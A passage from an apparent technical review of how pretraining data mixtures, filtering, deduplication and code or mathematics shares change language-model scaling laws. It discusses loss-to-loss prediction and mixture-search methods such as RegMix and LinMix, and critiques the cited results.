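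On the same data, rival laws have a median R² close to that of the variable-exponent law from Hamidieh and colleagues, which scored 0.906. They refitted the formula from Ye's team with added terms for model size and tokens, and it scored 0.910. Shukor's additive law scored 0.847. If the extra terms were simply added to Ye's formula, as the description suggests, the mixture shifts the predicted loss without changing how fast it falls. The variable exponent has a clearer advantage on the benchmark that each law fits worst, where the law from Hamidieh and colleagues had an R² of 0.874 and the extended formula had 0.554.

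The team then trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted to be best or worst. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedia articles. A balanced mixture had equal shares of all seven sources. The table gives bits per byte on the correct answers, so lower is better. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

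| Model and benchmark | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, HumanEval | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| 30 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| 30 million parameters, IFEval | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| 150 million parameters, HumanEval | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| 150 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| 150 million parameters, IFEval | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

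The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, but the full predicted order was right in only three. On IFEval, the balanced mixture beat the predicted best at 30 million parameters and practically tied with the predicted worst at 150 million. On GSM8K at 150 million, the predicted worst beat the balanced mixture. Code and mathematics also prepare a model for Python better than books and encyclopedias do, which is not very surprising.

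More importantly, these runs don't test whether the mixture changes the exponent. They cover two model sizes with one token budget each (three and five billion), and the rankings could have been the same if the mixture changed only the coefficient.

The law also gives odd results for extreme mixtures. For a single benchmark, its predicted best mixture puts as much weight as possible on the source with the largest adjustment. Without the team's limit of about 50%, the predicted best corpus for HumanEval would be all mathematics. Mathematics never exceeded a few per cent of the tokens in the 52 models, so the fit had no data on where adding more stops helping. For GSM8K, the law ranks encyclopedia articles above code, and its recommended mixture was half mathematics and 40% encyclopedia. This more likely reflects which models happen to be public than how these sources affect arithmetic.

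### Code and mathematics as partners and competitors

A second version of the law adds an interaction term for each pair of sources. A pair that helps has the same effect as adding tokens to the corpus, and the size of the effect depends on the logarithm of the scarcer source's token count. Code has strong positive interactions with mathematics (+2.40) and science (+2.55), while mathematics and books interact negatively.

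A positive interaction means only that the two sources together do more than their separate effects would suggest. It can be consistent with the fixed-budget ablations by Zhao and colleagues, in which adding standalone code lowered MATH scores. Code could make the mathematics data more useful and still lower the mathematics score by leaving room for less of that data.

Another difference is that Zhao's team counted solved problems, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues mostly measured how well models predicted the correct answers. Across Hamidieh's models, the rank correlation between bits per byte and the score was only −0.54 on HumanEval and −0.62 on GSM8K.

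The evidence for the interaction between code and mathematics is weak. Measuring it directly requires four corpora: one with both sources, one without code, one without mathematics and one with neither. The named DataDecide ablations include a corpus without code and a corpus with neither source, but none that removes only mathematics. The estimate must therefore rely on comparisons between model families that differ in many other ways.

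Another difficulty is that the formula uses a logarithm, which grows slowly. The bonus from ten billion tokens of mathematics is only 25% larger than the bonus from 100 million. The interaction therefore depends mostly on whether a corpus includes both sources, and it can't help a developer decide how much of each to use.

Adding the interactions improved the median R² only from 0.906 to 0.912. Controlled experiments like Zhao's remain better evidence of what happens when a developer replaces one data source with another.

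### Filtering, deduplication and rephrasing

The constants can also change when text from the same source goes through a different pipeline. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of a Common Crawl corpus and trained more than 2,000 models of up to eight billion parameters on them. Fourteen versions came from filters and deduplication, and a language model rewrote some or all of the text in the other nine. One filter closely resembles C4's rules, since it removes pages with curly brackets, "javascript" or "lorem ipsum".

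The team applied the filters one after another and fitted the standard law at each stage. These are the constants for the data penalty and the floor:

| Stage | Coefficient *B* | Exponent β | Floor *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter only | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| C4-style rules also applied | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

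No step improves the coefficient, the floor and the exponent all at once. The C4-style rules lower the coefficient but raise the floor, and deduplication lowers both but slightly reduces the exponent. At realistic scales, the lower coefficient matters more than the smaller exponent. With unrounded exponents, removing exact duplicates cuts the data penalty by half at 10 billion tokens and by 44% at 10 trillion. The smaller exponent would cancel this advantage only at around $10^{30}$ tokens.

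For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, the constants in the third row and the matching ones for model size imply a loss of about 10, which looks oddly high because guessing at random among the tokenizer's 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. The team may have fitted perplexity, for which 10 is an ordinary value, so the constants shouldn't be compared with those from other laws.

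The coefficient and exponent also rise and fall together across the filtered corpora, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Ardalani and colleagues describe this as a tension, in which a change that improves one constant worsens the other. Some of the correlation must come from the fitting. If the runs cluster around five billion tokens, any curve that fits well has to give roughly the same penalty there, so an error of +0.01 in the exponent raises the coefficient by about 25%. This effect explains roughly a third of the fall in the coefficient, on a logarithmic scale, between the last two rows of the table, and the rest looks like a real improvement.

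Deduplication reduced the compute needed the most. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text, but the fitted curves imply that a developer needs 100 times less compute to reach the same loss. Looser matching also removes pages that are about 70% alike, and its implied reduction is 300-fold compared with no deduplication and 10-fold compared with exact deduplication. These figures are inconsistent, since a 100-fold reduction followed by a 10-fold one would be 1,000-fold. They come from extrapolated curves, so only the direction of the effect is safe to rely on.

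For rephrasing, a seven-billion-parameter model turned web pages into questions and answers. The data exponent was 0.32 for natural text, 0.29 for rewritten text and 0.34 for a blend with one-third rewritten text. Blends did better than natural or rewritten text alone, and the best proportion changed with scale. The scaling curves often cross, so a single comparison at small scale can lead to the wrong choice of corpus.

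Filtering also changed the best split of compute between model size and training data. At roughly the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differed between corpora by up to a factor of 182.

These results cover ordinary English, because the team kept code and mathematics out of its main test texts. When an appendix included them, the standard fit failed. The estimated floor was near zero, which is impossible for real text, for 59% of all pairs of training and test text and for more than 90% of pairs involving technical subjects. When models trained on a C4-style corpus were tested on mathematics, for example, the estimated floor fell to near zero no matter how many runs were included, and the coefficients were unstable. Forcing the floor towards a plausible value made the fits steadier and preserved the general trends. But for code and mathematics,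 it remains unclear how much of a change in the constants comes from the filter and how much from the fit.

### When theory predicts a new exponent

Two theories from 2026 make different predictions about the exponent. Both replace the neural network with linear regression and treat knowledge as a long list of patterns, from very common to very rare.

Dai and Zheng assume that code, mathematics and prose share their most common patterns but have entirely separate rare ones. A network of limited size must divide its capacity among them. In a simple case with two sources that are equally difficult and have a typical distribution of patterns, capacity follows the square root of the share. If code is 10% of the data, it gets a quarter of the capacity, because $\sqrt{0.1}$ is a third of $\sqrt{0.9}$. Their predicted loss on source *i* is

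$$L_i \approx c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + \frac{A_i}{(h_i D)^{a_i}} + E_i$$

where $x_i$ is the capacity that source *i* gets. The share appears in the data penalty only through $h_i D$, the number of tokens from that source. Changing it therefore changes the coefficient and not the exponent, as in the derivation at the start. On the 64 models with 17 sources, this law had an average error of 1.5% with 85 constants, while the additive law had 2.2% with 595. All 64 models had the same size and the same number of tokens, so this comparison says nothing about exponents.

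Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, assume instead that two sources contain the same patterns at different frequencies. They call the source of interest the target and the other one the auxiliary. With *n* target samples and $n_2$ auxiliary samples, the information about the *j*-th pattern grows roughly as

$$n + n_2\,j^{\delta}$$

where δ is positive if rare patterns are more common in the auxiliary data. The target data then teach the common patterns and the auxiliary data teach the rare ones.

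Combining the two sources can beat either alone, but only if δ is greater than 1 and the auxiliary data grow more slowly than the target data, though not too slowly. For example, suppose δ is 2, the auxiliary data grow as $n^{0.75}$, and the quantity to be learned is moderately smooth (*s* = 1.5 in the paper's notation). The error then falls as $n^{-0.75}$ with either source alone and as $n^{-0.875}$ with both. With a million target samples, this means only about 32,000 auxiliary ones.

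Developers normally fix the shares of a mixture, so all sources grow at the same rate. That case falls just outside the favourable range. Under the formula, if a source rich in rare patterns has any fixed share above zero, its term eventually dominates for those patterns and sets the exponent. Removing the source therefore changes the exponent, while raising its share from 10% to 20% changes only the coefficient.

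Wu's model could reconcile the experiments. Shukor and colleagues varied the shares of sources that were always present and gained little from letting the exponents vary. Hamidieh and colleagues found a much smaller exponent when code was missing. In Wu's model, when code is the target, training on web text alone gives an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.75 if web text contains code's rare patterns less often (δ = −2, with the same smoothness as before). The theory doesn't support Hamidieh's assumption that the exponent changes in proportion to the share, although a small share would delay the benefit and could make the change look gradual in small runs.

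Whether Wu's model or Dai and Zheng's is closer to the truth depends on how much the rare patterns overlap. A rare Python idiom probably has no counterpart in a news article but may well appear in a tutorial. An exponent for "web text" would then depend on whether the filter kept the tutorials.

Wu and colleagues also tested their idea on a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target data were about 4 to 20 million tokens of StackExchange text, and the auxiliary data came from the other six sources in SlimPajama. Combining the two made the loss fall faster than using either alone when the auxiliary data grew as $n^{1.25}$, but not when they grew as $n^{0.75}$ or $n^{1.75}$. The experiment therefore found a favourable range of growth exponents, as the theory predicts, but above 1 instead of below it. The fivefold range of target tokens is also very narrow for measuring a scaling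 exponent.

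## Whether a scaling law fitted on one corpus holds for another

Suppose a developer has fitted a scaling law on one corpus and then changes the data. Whether the law still holds depends on which part of it the developer wants to keep:

- **The form.** Loss or accuracy follows the same kind of curve, perhaps with different constants.
- **The constants.** The floor, coefficients and exponents also stay the same, so old forecasts remain valid.
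- **The link from loss to accuracy.** Two models with the same loss on a reference text get the same benchmark scores, even if they trained on different corpora.
- **The split of compute.** The same ratio of tokens to parameters remains best.

A scaling law's functional form carries over to another corpus more easily than its other parts. The Apple law fitted general benchmarks on both of Apple's corpora, but only with new constants for each corpus.

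### Predicting average accuracy from loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on C4, RefinedWeb and RedPajama. Only RedPajama has sources besides web pages. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The team measured every model's loss on the same held-out C4 text, whichever corpus it had trained on, and related this loss to the average share of benchmark questions the model got wrong:

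$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The formula error rate = ε − *k*·exp(−γ*L*) predicts a model's error rate from *L*, its loss on C4 text, using fitted constants ε, *k* and γ. In an invented example with ε = 0.85, *k* = 2.5 and γ = 0.75, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 cuts the error rate from 59% to 47%. If *k* is 3 for a second corpus and the other constants are unchanged, a model trained on that corpus has an error rate of 53% at a loss of 3.0, compared with 59% for the first.

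The scaling law kept the same form across corpora, but its constants depended on the corpus. Models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but did no better on the benchmarks than models trained on RedPajama or RefinedWeb, so the relationship between loss and accuracy did not carry over from one corpus to another.

Within one corpus, the predictions were often very accurate. A scaling law fitted to five small runs on RedPajama predicted the C4 loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on 900 billion tokens with 300 times as much compute, to within 0.7%. Predicting benchmark scores took larger runs, which used a twentieth of the largest model's compute. The table, from Gadre and colleagues' 2025 version, shows how far the predicted error rates were from the real ones for models with 6.9 billion parameters. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science.

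| Training corpus | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

These errors are relative, so if a model actually gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, an 80% error means a prediction of either 54% or 6%, which is useless. The tiny errors for the average are partly due to luck. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the RedPajama error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

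An average is easier to predict partly because random errors cancel. If 17 tasks have independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is about a quarter of the error on a single task. Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps. Suppose ten tasks each go from chance to nearly perfect at a different loss, one at 3.0, the next at 2.9 and so on down to 2.1. The average improves steadily over the whole range, but nobody could predict any single task's jump from its earlier scores.

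A task that stays at chance doesn't make the prediction less accurate, because it adds a constant that ε absorbs. In a 46-task average, which the team also predicted to within 3%, a skill that unexpectedly rose from 0% to 40% would move the total by less than one point. The average can therefore be predicted accurately without any ability to predict programming skill. None of the 17 tasks in the table's last column requires writing a program or a worked solution.

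Gadre's team also tried to predict the loss of C4 models on code, and their predictions were often far off. Their predictions for German text were reliable, which is surprising because C4 was filtered to be English. A result in Paloma may explain the failures on code. A C4 model got worse at some kinds of text as training went on, and a power law that can only fall can't fit a rising loss.

### Translating losses between corpora

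Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a way to reuse a scaling law after a change of corpus. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, including FineWeb, a collection of mathematical and scientific text called Proof Pile 2, and the code used to train StarCoder. They then paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different corpora, and fitted a loss-to-loss law:

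$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model trained and tested on corpus 0, and $L_1$ is the loss of its counterpart trained and tested on corpus 1. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the loss floors from each corpus's scaling law. The formula subtracts one corpus's floor from its loss, rescales the difference and adds the other corpus's floor.

For example, suppose the floors are 1.8 for web text and 0.9 for code, with *K* = 0.8 and κ = 1.1. A web model with a loss of 2.8 has an avoidable loss of 1.0, so its code-trained counterpart should have a loss of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If a larger web model reaches 2.3, its counterpart should reach about 1.27.

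*K* rescales the penalties for limited model size and data, and κ multiplies both exponents. Over all pairs of corpora, *K* ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 but κ only from 0.88 to 1.13. The exponents were thus fairly similar even between English and code, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues estimated exponents for HumanEval of 0.45 with code in the training data and 0.18 without it. The two results don't conflict, because Brandfonbrener's team tested each model on the kind of text it had trained on. A model can learn code from code about as fast as another learns English from English, but this comparison doesn't measure how fast a model learns code from English.

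A second version of the law addresses this by comparing one model's losses on two texts. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a model's loss on FineWeb to predict its loss on StarCoder's code, κ was above 1, which means that equal reductions in web loss lower the code loss by less and less. For example, with *K* = 1 and κ exaggerated to 2, lowering the avoidable web loss from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the code loss by 0.75, but removing the remaining 0.5 lowers it by only 0.25. The fitted curves also ended well above the loss that training on code would give. If that is right, training only on web text leads to a higher minimum loss on code, as well as slower progress towards it. But the minimum losses are extrapolated, and the team names them as the most likely source of error in its fits.

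For correct answers to multiple-choice questions, κ was usually below 1, so progress sped up as the training loss fell. The team suspects that these questions resemble rare text, which models learn late.

The law is useful because it needs few new runs. With 88 models on an old corpus and eight on a new one, it described the new corpus's full set of runs with an R² of at least 0.986. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the eight runs alone had an R² between 0.45 and 0.975. The team also predicted the benchmark losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters on new corpora:

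| Benchmark | Reuse the old corpus's loss unchanged | Ordinary law from eight runs | Better of two loss-to-loss methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| ARC Easy | 24.8% | 16.8% | 10.2% |
| MMLU, humanities | 11.0% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 11.5% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The first column of errors shows how far off a developer would be in assuming that a result carries over. The last column slightly understates the prediction error because it uses whichever method turned out to be more accurate. On the humanities questions, the other method missed by 23.1%. All these tests are multiple choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight runs would be enough to predict performance on programming or written mathematics.

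*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach and tries to predict which changes to the data alter the exponents at all. It studies reversible and irreversible transformations of a dataset, and reports recovering data exponents to within 3% when moving from one type of transformation to another. Swapping every letter for another with a fixed key, for example, would be reversible because it loses no information. Adding a code source to C4 is a different sort of change because it brings in new documents.

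### Corpus against architecture

Brandfonbrener's models all had the same architecture and training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked what else could shift a loss-to-loss curve. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints from public models and from models they had trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. Their own models used either the Llama architecture, a transformer that can access every earlier token, or the very different Mamba, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text.

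The team measured the effect of each change as the area between the fitted curves before and after it. Changing the corpus gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the tokenizer and 0.02 each for the architecture, model size, context length and optimiser settings. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

Individual models show the same pattern. The models in the table below have about 420 million parameters and trained on about eight billion tokens. The validation loss is an average over five general corpora, and the other columns show losses on correct answers.

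| Corpus and architecture | Validation loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| C4, Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| C4, Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| The Pile, Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| The Pile, Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |

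The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA but far worse on MMLU, so no single formula that predicts benchmark scores from loss could be right for both.

I would not read the MMLU gap as a gap in knowledge, though.

In the standard version of MMLU in the team's evaluation software, the correct answer is a letter, and a model that gives all four letters equal probability has a loss of 1.39. Every model in the table has a higher loss than that. The FineWeb-Edu models may simply have learned from educational pages that a letter should come next. A FineWeb-Edu Llama with 365 million parameters had a loss of 3.52, while the slightly larger one had a loss of 2.24. That drop also looks more like the result of learning a format than of learning facts.

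The experiment included no benchmark for programming or written mathematics. The closest evidence is the loss on The Pile, which contains code and academic papers. The Llama trained on C4 had a loss of 4.05 on The Pile, compared with 2.75 for the Llama trained on The Pile. The gap was much smaller on C4 text, where the Llama trained on The Pile had a loss of about 3.7 and the one trained on C4 had a loss of about 3.2.

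The paper's subtitle, "Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws", is a little too strong. Some public models deviated from the curves for their corpus, possibly because they shared weights between their input and output layers, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this. A better architecture can also reach a given loss with less compute. The researchers found only that the architectures they tried have similar abilities when trained on the same corpus and compared at the same loss.

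### The best model size for facts and for code

If Brandfonbrener's law is exact, the best split of compute between model size and training tokens is the same for every corpus. For models matched in size and tokens, a lower loss on one corpus always means a lower loss on the other, so the same combination of size and tokens minimises both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this roughly true of their six corpora. Ardalani and colleagues got a very different result with their filtered corpora, but only after a long extrapolation.

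In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) kept the corpus fixed and changed the test. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. At each budget they varied the model size, fitted a parabola to the loss on correct answers and took the size at its lowest point as the best. About 58% of the training data was rich in facts and 20% contained code.

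Larger models trained on fewer tokens were best for factual questions, while smaller models trained on more tokens were best for code. The team then changed the mixture at the smallest compute budget, raising the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and, in separate runs, the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. Increasing either share raised the best model size for that skill, more clearly for code than for facts. When the two shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code.

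The earlier law in which a model learns code only from the code share *h* of its tokens explains this effect. With the same exponent α for parameters and data, minimising

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(hD)^{\alpha}}$$

with compute fixed at $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N^{*} = \Big(\frac{A}{B}\Big)^{1/(2\alpha)} \sqrt{\frac{hC}{6}}$$

so a code share four times as large doubles the best model size. A richer mixture supplies the same amount of code in fewer tokens, which leaves compute for a larger network. The remaining difference between the skills would come from *A*/*B*, which is larger if a skill depends more on capacity. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits this reading.

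The choice of validation text matters for the same reason. As the ratio of code to factual text rose, loss fell steadily on The Stack, a code corpus, but rose on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. None of these three validation sets represented a balance of both skills. With the original mixture, the best model size differed between validation sets by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. Across the altered mixtures, the difference reached almost 50%.

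These differences probably affect the loss less than their size suggests. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, making a one-billion-parameter model 30% larger and cutting its 20 billion training tokens to keep compute constant raises the predicted loss by only about 0.005. Making it 50% larger raises the loss by about 0.01, while doubling the tokens at the original size would lower it by 0.08. For code, changing the mixture mattered much more. Adding code at the smallest budget improved the loss on code benchmarks by more than moving up to the next budget with the original mixture did.

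### How often predictions of accuracy fail

Lourie and colleagues found a predictable trend in 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) in Gadre's experiment. Scores on the other 28 fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

The figure describes how one set of mostly small models did on a broad range of tasks, many of which were too hard for them, so it isn't a failure rate for benchmarks that a developer chose because small models already do well on them.

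Their comparison of validation sets is more relevant to a change of corpus. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4 text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve. When they used loss on 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when scores were plotted against loss on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when they were plotted against loss on code.

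Both charts show the same scores, and only the horizontal axis changes. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 50% on HellaSwag, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.0 on code and the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.2. A RedPajama model with a code loss of 2.0 must be much smaller, and might score 35% on HellaSwag. Comparing models at equal code loss therefore makes C4 look like the better corpus for HellaSwag, but only because training on C4 gives a higher loss on code.

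Details of the test can have a similar effect. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in Gadre's experiment but a smooth one when other researchers tested the DataDecide models with a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend with the DataDecide models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

Krajewski and colleagues presented their law as an answer to such claims of unreliability. Predicting accuracy directly from compute avoids the need to choose a validation set. They also found that prediction is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task, and recommend that researchers state the threshold they used. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) treats the two positions as compatible. It describes accuracy as generally noisier than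 loss but often following simple power laws under controlled conditions.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to use models below such a threshold. It gives models varying amounts of help with each question and fits accuracy as a function of both help and compute, because accuracy rises smoothly with help even in models that score near zero without it. This could be useful for a corpus like C4, but a curve fitted to hinted scores would still need checking on each new corpus. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier laws for accuracy had not been tested on problems as hard as graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

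Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for loss appear even in models with 4 to 34 million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so reusing settings tuned on one corpus to train on another could produce a difference in scaling that the text did not cause. Gadre's team reused its settings across corpora.

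According to the same paper, loss is a good guide to ability when the data stay fixed, but not when they change. It therefore recommends small experiments for comparing architectures but not, for now, corpora. Its estimates of the loss floor also varied widely between independent samples of runs, which is a problem for any loss-to-loss law that depends on such an estimate.

### What a scaling claim should state

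Researchers can test a claim on another corpus only if they know which conditions produced it. Seven matter most:

| Condition | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus version | The exact release, including any deduplication | Removing duplicates from The Pile shifted its loss-to-loss curve |
| Filters | The extractor, rules and classifier thresholds, in order | C4's public script and its published description treat curly brackets differently |
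| Proportions | Each source's share of the training tokens, at every stage | Code was 1.5% of the tokens collected for OLMo 3 but 6.9% of those used |
| Repetition | The number of passes through each source | OLMo 3 trained on its code about three times |
| Validation set | The text used to measure loss, and how much code it contains | Code and web text favour different model sizes and can reverse a comparison of corpora |
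| Metric | The task version, prompt, number of options and scoring rule | CommonsenseQA gave a smooth curve in one setup and an irregular one in another |
| Fitted range | The smallest and largest runs, tokens per parameter, tuning and any excluded scores | Leaving out one model raised a prediction error from 0.05% to 10.64% |

"Models trained on C4 can't program" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that models with up to 7.05 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter from a named C4 release, score at chance on HumanEval with one attempt per problem. The largest Apple run on C4 used 136.9 billion tokens, close to the 138 billion that Gadre's team counted in the corpus, though the counts aren't exactly comparable because the two teams used different tokenizers. A much longer run would have to repeat the corpus, so its result would be evidence about repeated data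 as well as about C4.

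## Choosing the share, repetition and timing of code and mathematics data

The cheapest way to set a data mixture is to follow a rule. Chen and colleagues describe several. Proportional sampling gives each source a share that matches its size, while uniform sampling gives every source the same share. Temperature sampling falls between the two. If source *i* makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the collected text, its share of the training tokens becomes

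$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*T* = 1 leaves the proportions unchanged, and a larger *T* flattens them. If a corpus is 98% web text and 2% code, *T* = 2 raises the share of code to 12.5%, and *T* = 3.33, which some multilingual models use, raises it to about 24%. The formula doesn't account for whether code is useful or how much of it there is. In a run as long as the whole corpus, a share of 12.5% means about six passes through the code. UniMax, another rule, limits the number of passes directly.

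These rules take almost no compute, and researchers still use them as baselines. Most recent methods involve training small models on many mixtures to improve on them.

### Mixture search with proxy models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used a procedure that later methods have kept in outline:

1. **Sample proportions.** The team drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of shares that add up to 1, and based it on the sources' natural proportions.
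2. **Train proxy models.** Each mixture trained one tiny model with a million parameters on a billion tokens.
3. **Fit a predictor.** A regression learned to predict the target from the shares. The target was the loss on Pile-CC, the part of The Pile that comes from Common Crawl.
4. **Optimise.** The regression scored a large number of new mixtures, which takes less than ten seconds for a million of them. The team averaged the best 100.
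5. **Train the large model.** The final model had a billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens of the chosen mixture.

The 512 proxies together used about 2% of the compute of the final run. This saving depends on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, the assumption that a mixture that is better for a tiny model is also better for a large one. They tested it by training 64 models with a billion parameters each on different mixtures, and the predicted and actual rankings by web loss had a correlation of 0.97. Training many proxies briefly also worked better than training a few for longer. A regression fitted to 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each was more accurate than one fitted to 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

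In the final comparison, the average score across 13 benchmarks was 46.6% with the Pile's original, hand-chosen proportions and 48.6% with RegMix. Training on Pile-CC alone gave 48.5%, which is no worse given the variation between runs. A developer could therefore have done about as well on this average by skipping the search and leaving out every other source, including GitHub.

That result makes sense given the benchmarks, which include HellaSwag, PIQA, LAMBADA and several reading tests. None of the 13 requires a program or a worked calculation. The same limitation applies to the best-known finding in *RegMix*, that web text has the strongest link with benchmark scores. That finding is also about *loss* on web text. Among the 64 larger models, those with the lowest loss on Pile-CC had the highest scores, but this does not show that a larger *share* of web text raises scores.

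The same experiments weakly suggest that mathematics behaves differently. The loss on one source, a set of generated school-style problems called DM Mathematics, roughly followed a power law in that source's share of the mixture, whereas for most sources the share alone predicted the loss poorly. The other sources apparently taught the models little about these problems, so keeping them would not help a search that aims only at web loss.

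None of the small runs beat The Pile's original proportions on every source. Developers therefore have to choose which loss to minimize before the search begins, and that choice can determine how much code and mathematics data the model gets.

### How the target changes the mixture

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) ran the search separately for three skills. Its corpus had 40 domains: 24 web topics, 15 programming languages from Stack-Edu and the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC-Math. About 47% of the 416 billion tokens were web text, 40% code and 13% mathematics, so even before any adjustment the shares of code and mathematics were far larger than in most pretraining corpora.

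In LinMix, Baniecki and colleagues mainly change the first step of the search. With 40 domains and a limit on each, nearly all the random mixtures that RegMix's default settings produce break at least one limit. Settings that avoid this produce mixtures close to the natural proportions, which makes it hard to see the effect of any one domain. LinMix instead puts the domains in random order and fills each to its limit until the mixture is complete.

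Suppose a corpus is 40% news, 30% science pages, 20% code and 10% mathematics, and no domain may exceed twice its natural share. If domains are filled to their limits in the random order mathematics, code, science, news, the mixture gets 20% mathematics, 40% code, 40% science and no news. If the next proxy model uses the reverse order, it gets 80% news and 20% science. After a few hundred such runs, each domain has been at its limit in some mixtures and absent from others, in many combinations. A linear regression can then estimate the value of each domain, and the best mixture fills the most valuable domains first.

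For each of two sampling methods, LinMix's and the Dirichlet method, the team trained 512 proxy models with 100 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each. They scored the models by bits per byte on the training questions of HellaSwag, MBPP and GSM8K. The mixture for HellaSwag reduced the share of code and mathematics. The MBPP mixture raised the share of programming languages and web pages about software, and the GSM8K mixture raised the share of mathematics and science.

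They then trained a model with about four billion parameters on 80 billion tokens of each chosen mixture. The competing methods were RegMix and Olmix. Olmix fits the exponential mixing law of Ye and colleagues. All scores are percentages.

| Target of the search | Test | Natural proportions | RegMix | Olmix | LinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | 63.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
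| HellaSwag | PIQA | 76.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| MBPP | HumanEval | 21.3 | 21.3 | 24.4 | 28.0 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 21.4 | 13.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 16.2 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 26.6 |

RegMix's mixture scored 13.5% on GSM8K, well below the score for leaving the corpus unchanged, so a bad search can give a worse mixture than not searching at all. RegMix chose similar mixtures for all three targets, which suggests that its regression had failed to learn how the targets differ.

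LinMix leads by 14 points on MBPP, or 70 of 500 problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the gain may come from the choice of programming languages, because MBPP tests only Python and 14 of the 15 code domains are not Python. On HumanEval, LinMix's lead over Olmix is only six of 164 problems. Only one large model was trained on each mixture, so it is unknown how much these scores would vary between runs.

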